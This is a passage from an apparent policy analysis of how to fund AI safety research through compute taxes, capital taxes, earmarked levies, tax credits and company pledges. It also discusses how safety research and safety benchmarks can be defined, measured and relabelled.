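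Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. When α equals β, a higher price helps only if a 1 percent rise in performance makes safety more than 1 percent worse for the same safety effort. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. But that experiment measured how well chatbots behaved and may reveal little about preventing disasters with much more capable systems.

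### Helping one developer, or evening up the race

A government could also charge developers different prices, for example by exempting some from the tax. In the model, charging a single developer a low enough price brings the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Its rivals can barely compete, so the favoured developer no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

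This result depends on the prize being fixed. If the developer also wants more capable AI for its own sake, it will keep trying to improve performance even without serious rivals. The model also leaves out the danger of giving one company so much power.

A smaller subsidy can do harm if it gives one developer only a slight lead, because the other may try to catch up by cutting back on safety. Jensen and colleagues tested what happened when one or both of two developers paid half price for compute, with one twice as productive as the other at improving performance. When better performance makes safety considerably harder, subsidising only the more productive developer is the best of these options. Subsidising the less productive one narrows the gap between them, which gives both more reason to neglect safety. If better performance makes safety very much harder, it is best to subsidise neither.

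The result changes if θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster. Both are then willing to invest in safety, but a wide gap between them pushes the laggard to skimp on it, so helping the laggard is better.

Subsidizing the more careful developer improves safety if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, the subsidy can backfire because the rival takes more risk to keep up. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, the careful developer may not cut its own safety as much in response. All these results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they have not been proven to hold in general.

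The findings are a reason for caution about exempting smaller companies. Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to AI companies with revenue above a threshold. Under a compute tax, a similar exemption for a company far behind the leaders would matter little, but exempting one just behind them could make the race closer.

Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes from a model that simply changing prices isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. Taxes or subsidies that depend on what developers do are probably much better, such as a discount on compute for those who pass a safety audit. A developer could then lower its tax bill by making its system safer, whereas under a flat compute tax it can do so only by using less compute.

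### The case against taxing compute

Albrecht's main objection rests on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume and not the inputs businesses use to produce it. Suppose a drug company can test a set of compounds with $100 of compute or $110 of laboratory work. A 20 percent tax on compute raises the cost of the first option to $120, so the company switches to the laboratory. The government collects nothing, and the company uses an extra $10 of resources to get the same result. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without changing how the company made it.

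Many products use compute, from weather forecasts to fraud detection, so the waste from taxing it could spread widely. But as Albrecht notes, this kind of waste grows with the square of the tax rate, so the objection is much weaker for small taxes. With an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent levy on the four companies' investment would waste about half a cent for each dollar it raised, a 4.9 percent levy would waste 2.4 cents, and a 75 percent levy would waste about 30 cents. The waste would therefore matter little when raising a few billion dollars for research, but it would be a serious concern when raising 1 percent of GDP.

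The Diamond–Mirrlees result is about raising revenue, so it doesn't rule out charging producers for harm to other people. Albrecht accepts this principle but suggests that compute may do other people more good than harm, in which case the right policy could even be a subsidy. A company that buys chips helps chipmakers learn to produce them more cheaply, and cheaper computing helps inventors in other industries.

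Both effects can exist at once. If a dollar of compute brings other people 3 cents of benefit and 5 cents of expected harm, the right tax is 2 percent. Albrecht is generally sceptical of such arguments, because people on either side can simply assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. This is a fair criticism of any precise tax rate, but a rate of zero also implies a judgement that the benefits and harms to others cancel out.

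Even a correctly calculated Pigouvian tax works badly when developers disagree about the risk. Suppose a training run would earn a developer $95 million but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, so the developer should not go ahead. The Pigouvian tax is $90 million, the expected harm to others. A developer that knows the true risk adds its own expected loss of $10 million to the tax and cancels the run. One that believes the risk is only 0.1 percent adds $1 million instead, for a total of $91 million, so it pays the tax and goes ahead.

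A tax of $99 million would stop the overconfident developer, but it would also stop the well-informed one from doing a worthwhile run valued at $105 million. No single rate suits both developers, because the tax corrects for harm to others but not for mistaken beliefs. The effect of a compulsory safety test would depend much less on what each developer believes.

Bayesian Investor accepts that a compute tax is inefficient, but argues that avoiding ruin will soon matter more than making society as rich as possible. The blog proposes the tax only for an emergency in which AI suddenly replaces many workers and tax revenue collapses, and only after a 30 percent value-added tax, a 2 percent land tax and a 35 percent corporate tax have still left a trillion-dollar gap. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary emergency tax, but it doesn't help the case for funding safety research this way, because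 a government can find a few billion dollars without resorting to its worst taxes.

### Taxing capital in general

A broader option is to tax the income from all capital, such as profits, interest and dividends, whether or not it relates to AI. The traditional argument against this, associated with the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, is that the longer people save, the larger the share of their potential savings they lose to the tax, so they save and invest less. If savings earn 5 percent a year and a 40 percent tax reduces this to 3 percent, a saver has about 2 percent less after one year but 44 percent less after thirty.

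Workers may end up paying part of the tax. If investors can easily move their money abroad, they will do so until the after-tax return matches what they could get there. That leaves workers with less equipment, and their wages fall. Albrecht argues that AI makes this problem worse, because it makes capital more mobile and a closer substitute for labour.

The main argument for taxing compute or capital is that much of the gain from AI is likely to go to the owners of capital, whose income governments already tax more lightly than wages. Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more effectively than create a special tax on AI, because they are more worried about the national debt. They cite a study in which faster growth from AI reduces the federal debt projected for 2056, but still leaves it at about 126 percent of GDP in the best case, compared with 101 percent today. Safety research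 would have to compete with debt reduction for any new revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum investors need to make it, and rent, which is anything they earn beyond that. Suppose investors need $8 a year to put $100 into a data centre, and they expect it to earn $10. A 50 percent tax on all its earnings leaves them with $5, so they don't build it. A 50 percent tax on the rent alone takes $1 and leaves them with $9, so they still build it. If a few AI companies come to dominate the market, a tax on their rents could raise a lot of money without discouraging investment.

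Rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks. A company that earns huge profits may be one of ten that investors backed, nine of which failed. A tax that takes most of the winner's profits and gives nothing back to the losers would discourage such investments. A special tax on windfall profits has the same problem, and Gordon and Patel warn that it might take years to bring in much money.

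Korinek and Lockwood also expect the best tax base to change as AI advances. They favour taxes on consumption, including tokens that people buy for their own use, while people still do most of the consuming. Compute taxes are a second choice at this stage, for when consumption taxes don't work well. But if AI systems eventually own most capital and use most of the output for their own purposes, consumption taxes would miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax capital itself, including compute. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. With less flexible preferences and very productive AI, it rises to about 11 percent.

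Compute is still not the natural source of money for safety research today. Raising $34 billion would take only about 0.1 percent of American GDP, compared with nearly 5 percent of the four companies' investment. A tax on rents or consumption also wouldn't raise the price of compute for researchers. The case for a compute tax is stronger if policymakers also want to slow AI down.

### Should the law reserve the money for safety?

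The law reserves the revenue from an earmarked tax for a particular purpose. Voters may accept a new tax more readily if they know what it pays for. An earmark can also protect researchers from yearly budget disputes, which matters for projects that take several years. It also seems fair that the companies creating a risk should pay for research to reduce it.

The revenue from a levy on AI investment would depend on how much companies invest, not on how much useful research there is to fund. If investment fell by half, so would the revenue, much as a fall in AI share prices would shrink several of the largest donors' gifts. Researchers who depended on the levy would also have a financial interest in the growth of the industry they study.

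An earmark doesn't guarantee that all the money is additional either. If a government would have spent $1 billion on safety research anyway, and cuts that spending when a levy brings in $7 billion, research gains only $6 billion. Private donors might also give less, in some cases because they own shares in AI companies and a tax on those companies lowers the shares' value. A 1 percent fall in the value of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion stake would cost it about $1.7 billion, although only a small part of that would have gone to safety research.

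A fund that can carry money over from one year to the next would solve some of these problems. It could build a reserve while the field trains more researchers, then keep paying them if investment later falls. The government would still have to protect the reserve from other uses.

The best-known American proposals of 2026 would spend the money on other things. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes several of them as plans to "spread the wealth of the AI boom". These are some examples:

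- Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use, with larger ones paying more. According to Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, she argued that it could help families with their electricity bills.
- Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres to help the communities and workers they affect most.
- One bill would tax tokens and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports.
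- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent tax on large AI companies, which they would pay in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and make payments to everyone in the country.

Sanders estimates that his fund could be worth $7 trillion. The bill would pay out 5 percent of the fund each year, or about $1,000 per person, though the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives the payment as monthly. The payments would total $350 billion a year, so reserving a tenth for safety research would provide the $34 billion discussed above. However, the tax would probably reduce the companies' value and therefore the size of the fund.

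Trout's insurance scheme is closer to an earmarked safety tax, because fees on large training runs would help pay for safety research. Unlike a flat tax on chips, the fees would depend on each run's estimated risk, so developers would have a reason to make runs safer and not just smaller. But research funding would still depend on how dangerous experts think AI is, which is a poor guide to how much useful work researchers can do.

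## Can subsidies and tax credits get AI companies to do more safety research?

A tax credit would probably lead AI companies to spend more on safety research. If it worked like ordinary research credits, each dollar of credit might add about a dollar of research. But the best-known American proposal, a 25 percent credit, could pay companies mostly for work they would do anyway. Voluntary promises look less reliable. In 2023, OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power to a safety team that broke up within a year.

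### Safety work that companies already have reason to do

Companies do some safety work for commercial reasons, because a chatbot that insults customers or gives them bad legal advice loses its owner sales. But safety does not always increase sales. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) contrasts Ford, which offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet, with Volvo, which gave away the design of its three-point belt in 1959 and built a lasting reputation for safety.

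Tsoy (2026) models these commercial incentives in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms bear the cost of the model's mistakes. First the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider and decides how much more safety training to do for its own use. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

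More safety training makes mistakes rarer, but with diminishing returns. In a simple version of the model, a firm that spends k thousand dollars on safety work loses 100/k thousand dollars to accidents. Its total cost is lowest when it spends $10,000. If the provider's work replaces $4,000 of the firm's own, the firm spends only $6,000. The provider's work crowds out the firm's dollar for dollar, and the firm does none once the provider's work replaces $10,000 of its own.

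Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes firms to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals. With five firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), each does about 1.9 times the industry's profit-maximising amount in the simple version of the model. That may still be too little for society, because industry profit doesn't include the harm that accidents do to consumers. But adding firms can reduce safety work, since each then has a smaller business to protect.

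The provider is more likely to do too little safety work. This work is a public good within the market because it helps every firm at once, but the provider collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it keeps half, charges flat subscriptions, and has to do four times as much work to double the benefit. Then, as long as the firms still do some work of their own, the provider does only a quarter of the work that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

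Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes, where these commercial incentives are much weaker. A travel agency bears much of the cost when its chatbot misleads a customer, but a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

The model also has only one provider, so it leaves out competition between providers. In a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, competition can lead developers racing towards more advanced AI to favour speed over safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Competition may therefore encourage safety among the firms that use AI models but discourage it among the companies that build them.

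### Audits, fines and subsidies compared

A government can raise a firm's safety work with a minimum standard that auditors check, a fine for accidents, or a subsidy. In the simple version of Tsoy's model, leaving out the provider's work, each of the three policies below raises it from 10 to 14.1:

| Policy | Safety work | Total cost to the firm | Effect on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | None |
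| Minimum standard of 14.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 | Pays for audits |
| Fine equal to the firm's loss from each accident | 14.1 | 28.3 | Receives 7.1 |
| Subsidy of 50 percent | 14.1 | 14.1 | Pays 7.1 |

The standard adds almost nothing to the firm's costs, because it requires only a little more safety work than the firm would choose. The fine costs the firm far more, since it pays for every accident that still happens. The subsidy leaves the firm better off but uses public money. Tsoy warns that strict standards and heavy fines could lead firms to stop using AI, or the provider to leave the market. The comparison favours audits because it assumes that auditors can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly.

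Who should get a subsidy depends on who does the safety research. If the firms still do some of their own, subsidising the provider mostly replaces their work, so subsidising the firms raises safety more. If the provider does all the research, the subsidy should go to the provider. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are racing, helping one that is only slightly more careful than its rivals can reduce safety.

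Standards can fail too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, models one company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe, presumably because the first company then leaves more of the safety work to the second. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance, since each can rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy's model has no such effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier paper represents costs, bargaining and competition. Whether a weak standard does harm therefore depends on market details that nobody has measured well.

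### A 25 percent credit

The most specific tax proposal comes from an American advocacy group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from 2025, recommends a 25 percent credit for companies that meet three conditions:

- They spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year.
- They publish the findings, with sensitive details removed where necessary.
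- They maintain a public policy for managing the risks of their systems.

Eight kinds of research would qualify: governance, security, safety (defined here as robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human–AI collaboration. They cover much more than research to prevent serious harm. A company could meet the first condition by spending more on privacy, which its business customers probably demand anyway. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, with advice from technical agencies, and it would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

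The actual subsidy could be far below 25 percent. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the group's proposal with a hypothetical developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A quarter of that spending is $10 million, which Haykel describes as tax-free income. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, this saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the research cost. A true 25 percent credit would cut its tax bill by $10 million.

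An AI developer can spend heavily on research for years before it makes a profit. A company that makes a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives it nothing that year. Haykel suggests the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell their credits.

Requiring spending to rise is a poor way to reward new research. A company that spent $40 million last year gets nothing if it spends the same again, but if it spends $40.1 million, a true credit pays it about $10 million, almost all of it for research it was already doing. A company whose safety budget is growing anyway gets the credit without changing its plans, while one that has just had an unusually expensive year may lose it.

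Paying only for the increase over last year would save public money but weaken the incentive to do more research. An extra dollar of research this year would earn the company 25 cents, but it would also raise the baseline for next year and cost the company 25 cents of credit then. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the company would gain only about 2 cents. Measuring the increase from a fixed past year would let the company keep the full 25 cents. But the fixed year becomes less useful as time passes, because more of the growth since then would have happened without the credit.

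The publication rule makes the research more valuable to everyone else but less valuable to the company. If keeping a technique secret is worth $15 million to a company and the tax credit for developing it is worth $10 million, the company will keep the secret. So companies are most likely to claim the credit for work they would have published anyway. Arbel suggests softening this conflict by letting companies patent safety techniques but requiring them to license the techniques to anyone for a modest fee. The inventor would earn something from each competitor that uses the technique, although even a modest fee could slow its spread.

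Americans for Responsible Innovation began promoting the credit to Republicans in March 2025, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group wanted it in that year's budget reconciliation package, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The package became law in July 2025, apparently without the credit. It did let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. The deduction helps safety and capability research equally, so it gives companies no reason to shift from one to the other.

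### Credits for buyers and penalties for unsafe developers

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme that includes a tax credit. They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, and that American politicians will reject rules that seem to slow the country down in a race with China. They expect less opposition to a tax credit because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

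Their scheme has three parts. The first is a credit for safety research. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, lists the spending it would cover:

- training staff in secure design
- alignment research
- testing systems against attacks
- work on understanding how AI systems reach their decisions

The draft would start with broad categories that officials can verify, then refine them as the field develops. Arbel's essay gives no rate for this credit.

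The model is the American tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to attract much commercial research. Congress created it in 1983, and regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel stresses that drug companies were already rich enough to afford this research, so the credit changed what they chose to spend money on. The comparison is apt because leading AI companies are also well funded. But the same law gave makers of orphan drugs seven years without direct competition, so the approvals don't show what the credit would have achieved alone.

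The second part is a tax credit for people and businesses that buy AI services certified as safe. At Arbel's illustrative rate of 10 percent, a business that spends $1 million a year on a certified service would get $100,000 back, and a provider without a certificate would have to cut its price by 10 percent to compete. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have the same incentive to get certified, much as American tax advantages for efficient appliances led manufacturers abroad to redesign theirs.

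Because this credit pays for safer products, companies would benefit from adopting good methods that others discovered. Research funding doesn't give them this incentive, so it can produce methods that developers ignore. However, the credit could become very expensive. It would cost $5 billion a year on $50 billion of sales, about three times the traceable outside funding for safety research in 2026. If every major provider qualified, the credit would no longer favour any of them over the others and would only make AI cheaper to use.

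The third part takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety research. *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, the 2025 draft by Eyal and Arbel, also proposes escalating tax penalties for companies that break safety standards. Without such penalties, taking back the credit is a weak deterrent. A company that received $50 million in credits and then caused $10 billion of damage would lose only the $50 million. A company that never claimed the credit would lose nothing, so the developers most likely to cause an accident would have the least reason to claim it. Penalties are an unreliable source of research money because they bring in the most after something has gone wrong.

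The scheme still appears to be an academic proposal. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI safety and that companies could lobby for weak standards or move abroad. Another objection is that companies might relabel ordinary work as safety research. Arbel accepts this is a real concern but thinks elaborate schemes to capture a modest subsidy would not be worth the damage to a company's reputation.

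### How much research does a credit add?

No country appears to have tested a tax credit specifically for AI safety research, so the best guide is evidence on tax credits for research in general. The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed that evidence in 2000 and concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads to about a dollar of additional research. The studies they reviewed covered many industries, and AI companies may respond differently.

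The table shows what this would mean for a 25 percent credit if companies already spent $1 billion a year on safety research, an illustrative figure. Elasticity here is the percentage by which research rises when its price falls by 1 percent.

| Elasticity | Total research | Cost of the credit | Extra research per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $250 million | $0 |
| 0.5 | $1,155 million | $289 million | $0.54 |
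| 1 | $1,333 million | $333 million | $1.00 |
| 2 | $1,778 million | $444 million | $1.75 |

Hall and Van Reenen's conclusion corresponds to an elasticity of about 1. At that elasticity, the company spends as much of its own money as before, and the government pays for all the extra research. If the elasticity is only 0.5, the company's own spending on safety falls by about $134 million, which it can use for capability research instead. Officials can't tell from the claims alone which case applies, because they see the total research but not what the company would have done without the credit.

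A $333 million grant to independent researchers would also buy $333 million of research if it did not displace other funding. The credit's advantage is that it reaches researchers with access to the most advanced models. A grant lets the funder choose the projects, and independent researchers have no commercial reason to hide bad results.

More spending also doesn't always mean more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much government research money in the United States went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, whose numbers grow slowly. He estimated that this led conventional studies to overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50 percent. The concern is particularly relevant to AI safety, where Coefficient Giving already finds people scarcer than money. If a credit helps companies raise salaries, some of the researchers they hire will come from nonprofits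 and universities, so the field as a whole will gain less than the companies report. Compute is less of a problem, since companies can buy chips faster than they can train researchers.

Ordinary credits are also worth less than their headline rates. Compute Law Blog gives the US rates as 20 percent of research spending above a base amount, or 14 percent under a simpler method. The simpler method applies to spending above half of the company's average over the previous three years. One more dollar of research therefore earns 14 cents now but reduces the credit by 7 cents in total over the next three years. Much safety research probably qualifies already, but so does capability research. Only a separate safety credit would make safety research cheaper relative to capability research.

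Even a tax credit that added a dollar of research for every dollar it cost the government could be much too small. A 25 percent credit lowers the price of research as much as a match of one dollar for every three the company spends. That rate is right only if the company receives three quarters of the benefit from its safety research. If it receives a tenth, the right rate is 90 percent. Research on everyday reliability may be near the first case, but research on protection against a catastrophe is surely far closer to the second.

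### OpenAI's compute pledge and later promises

Companies can also promise to do more safety research without being paid. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Less than a year later the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

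Arbel puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, but does not say of what total. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own figure. The resignations and Leike's account are good evidence that the team received less than it expected, but they don't show how far OpenAI fell short.

The promise also covered only 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, although Americans for Responsible Innovation describes it as 20 percent of the company's compute budget. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise while giving safety a shrinking share of its compute. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a fifth of what it has today will be only 5 percent of the total in a year and less than 0.1 percent in four years.

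More recent promises by AI companies include money for outside researchers, such as OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. These promises are easier to check, because the recipient can confirm that the money arrived, but they don't commit companies to doing any particular amount of safety research themselves. Anthropic has disclosed that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If research uses about three quarters of Anthropic's compute, that is between 4 and 5 percent of the total. A single week is weak evidence, and the figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

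Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company that did this alone could fall behind its rivals, so it might promise a share of its current compute to safety on condition that they do the same. The promise would be more credible if an outside auditor checked the share every few months and the company had to pay a penalty for missing it.

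### Where would the extra compute come from?

Chips that a company uses for safety research can't serve customers or train more capable models at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an unrefereed paper by the economist Li Gan, examines which of these uses should be cut back. It models a single AI company under a regulator that can observe and enforce how the company uses its compute. The modeled company has no aims of its own, so the results describe what a regulator should require, not what a company would do voluntarily.

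The model covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. The regulator wants to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but limits how much service customers lose and how long progress can be delayed.

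Suppose the regulator wants one more percentage point of compute to go to safety. Taking it from customers gives them less service now but causes no delay. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. That gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new capability arrives, although the company also spends longer at each dangerous stage. On balance, in the main scenario, taking the point from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers.

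But the delay also has a cost for customers. They wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need when it ends. Gan therefore compares how much risk each source removes for every unit of service that customers lose:

| After capability research ends | Customers' share of compute | Risk removed, if customers give up compute | Risk removed, if capability research does |
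|---|---|---|---|
| All the freed chips serve customers | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of them do | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research, and the two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 percent of the compute. If customers would get more than that, delay has a large downside and the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they would get less, it should come from capability research.

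The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If customers lose about a third of their services, instead of the 11.5 percent in the main scenario, the threshold rises above 100 percent and capability research should always give way. The threshold ranges from about 37 percent to more than 200 percent, depending on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. It also rises with the share of compute that capability research uses at the start, and if that share is above 64 percent, capability research should give way whatever happens later.

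Anthropic may already be in that position. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more also covers free users and internal work, so capability research alone could still be below 64 percent. If it is above 64 percent, then under the model Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability research rather than by serving customers less.

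Part of the modelled fall in the chance of catastrophe, from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent, comes from doing most of the safety work early. The company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and then cuts the share, so customers give up compute mainly while the models are still relatively weak. If safety research instead gets a constant 14.8 percent of compute, customers lose the same 11.5 percent of their services, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to only about 58 percent.

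These figures are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore assumes that safety research is quite effective and can't be used as evidence for this.

A company would have little reason to follow this plan voluntarily, since it would lose sales or fall behind rivals while other people got most of the added safety. A tax credit could cover some of the cost, but probably not enough. Almost tripling safety's share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, would take a credit of about 66 percent if the elasticity were 1. A 25 percent credit would be enough only if the elasticity were about 3.8, far above the value that Hall and Van Reenen's review suggests for ordinary research.

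## Can anyone measure what counts as safety research and what it achieves?

Researchers can measure whether a method makes a particular model less likely to deceive its users or obey a harmful request, but not yet how much a dollar of research lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Funders also don't agree on what counts as safety research. A vague definition lets companies collect safety funding for other work, and the right amount to spend depends heavily on what the research achieves.

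### What counts

Definitions of safety research differ mainly in how much they cover. The Singapore Consensus leaves out research on AI policy, while the tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would include governance and data privacy. Coefficient Giving's totals include security and fieldbuilding.

These differences can double or halve a company's reported total. Suppose a company spends $40 million on preventing serious harm, $30 million on training models to give answers that people prefer, $20 million on privacy and $10 million on governance. It could probably report all $100 million under the tax-credit definition, but only $40 million under a definition limited to preventing serious harm.

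*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging research by its effect instead of its subject. To count as safety research, work should improve safety in ways that researchers can distinguish from general gains in capability. This test is sensible for finished work, but a funder reading an application has only a description of what the researchers hope to find.

Labels are a poor guide to what counts as safety research. Ren and colleagues argue that people tend to treat work by well-known safety teams as safety research by default, even when it closely resembles ordinary capability research. They add that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. A count of papers or grants based on these labels therefore partly measures who did the work and who paid for it.

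### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Training a model to follow instructions has this effect, since people prefer a model that does what they ask and does it well.

Spillover into dangerous capabilities can make an otherwise worthwhile project not worth funding. Suppose a project costs $8 million and directly lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in a billion. At $10 million a life, that is worth about $10.2 million to Americans. If the project also speeds up dangerous capabilities, and this adds 1 in a billion to the risk, the net benefit falls to $6.8 million, which is less than the cost.

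But spillover can also help, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their product, and the extra capability may be useful in itself. A rule against all spillover could exclude some of the most widely used methods, so a funder needs to know a method's net effect on risk.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

Ren and colleagues tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. These are some of the results for chat models:

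| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| Everyday moral judgement | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
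| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the benchmarks in the first four rows look much like capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety.

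The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, using the same questions. One had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers, while the other's correlation was 20.1 percent.

The study doesn't measure capability spillover directly. A high correlation shows that more capable models score better on a safety test, but not that research aimed at the test makes models more capable. To measure spillover, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one model and test its capability before and after. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

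They also conclude that the theoretical arguments behind much alignment research are a counterproductive guide to what to study. That goes further than their evidence, which covers only areas with established benchmarks, and some of the most important problems may not have one yet.

Later studies mostly tested how models behave, and found much weaker links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on questions about human rights and scored how well their answers avoided harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on average safety. Within the Gemini family, similar gains in capability came with safety gains of about 0.1 or less.

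These results are compatible with the 2024 study, which also found low or negative correlations on several tests of behaviour. They are a reason to keep funding safety research separately, since recent gains in capability alone don't seem to have made models much safer.

A funder still can't rely on a single score. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) on up to 22 models. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

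Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score for not completing harmful tasks but the worst for recognising that a harmless record was harmless. Its good score may partly reflect limited ability, because that benchmark measures only how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

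Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between these two abilities in a sample of seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

### Relabelling

When money depends on a definition, companies have a reason to make more of their spending fit it. The best evidence comes from ordinary research and development. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cut the profit tax of high-tech firms to 15 percent if their research spending reached a set share of sales. From 2008 the normal rate was 25 percent, and the threshold was 3, 4 or 6 percent depending on the firm's size. A large firm just below 3 percent could therefore gain a great deal by reporting slightly more research spending.

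Many firms reported just enough research spending to qualify. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses fell sharply among firms at the threshold, which suggested that some had relabelled existing costs. Chen, Liu and colleagues fitted a model of firms' choices to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 percent of the reported research spending was relabelled.

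Relabelling on this scale would badly weaken a tax credit that pays only for increases in spending. Suppose an AI company spent $100 million on safety research last year and spends $105 million this year. A 25 percent credit on the increase costs the government $1.25 million, or 25 cents for each new dollar of safety research. If the company also relabels other work as safety research, so that relabelled work makes up 24.2 percent of the spending it reports this year, it reports about $138.5 million. The credit then costs $9.6 million, or $1.93 for each new dollar actually spent on safety research.

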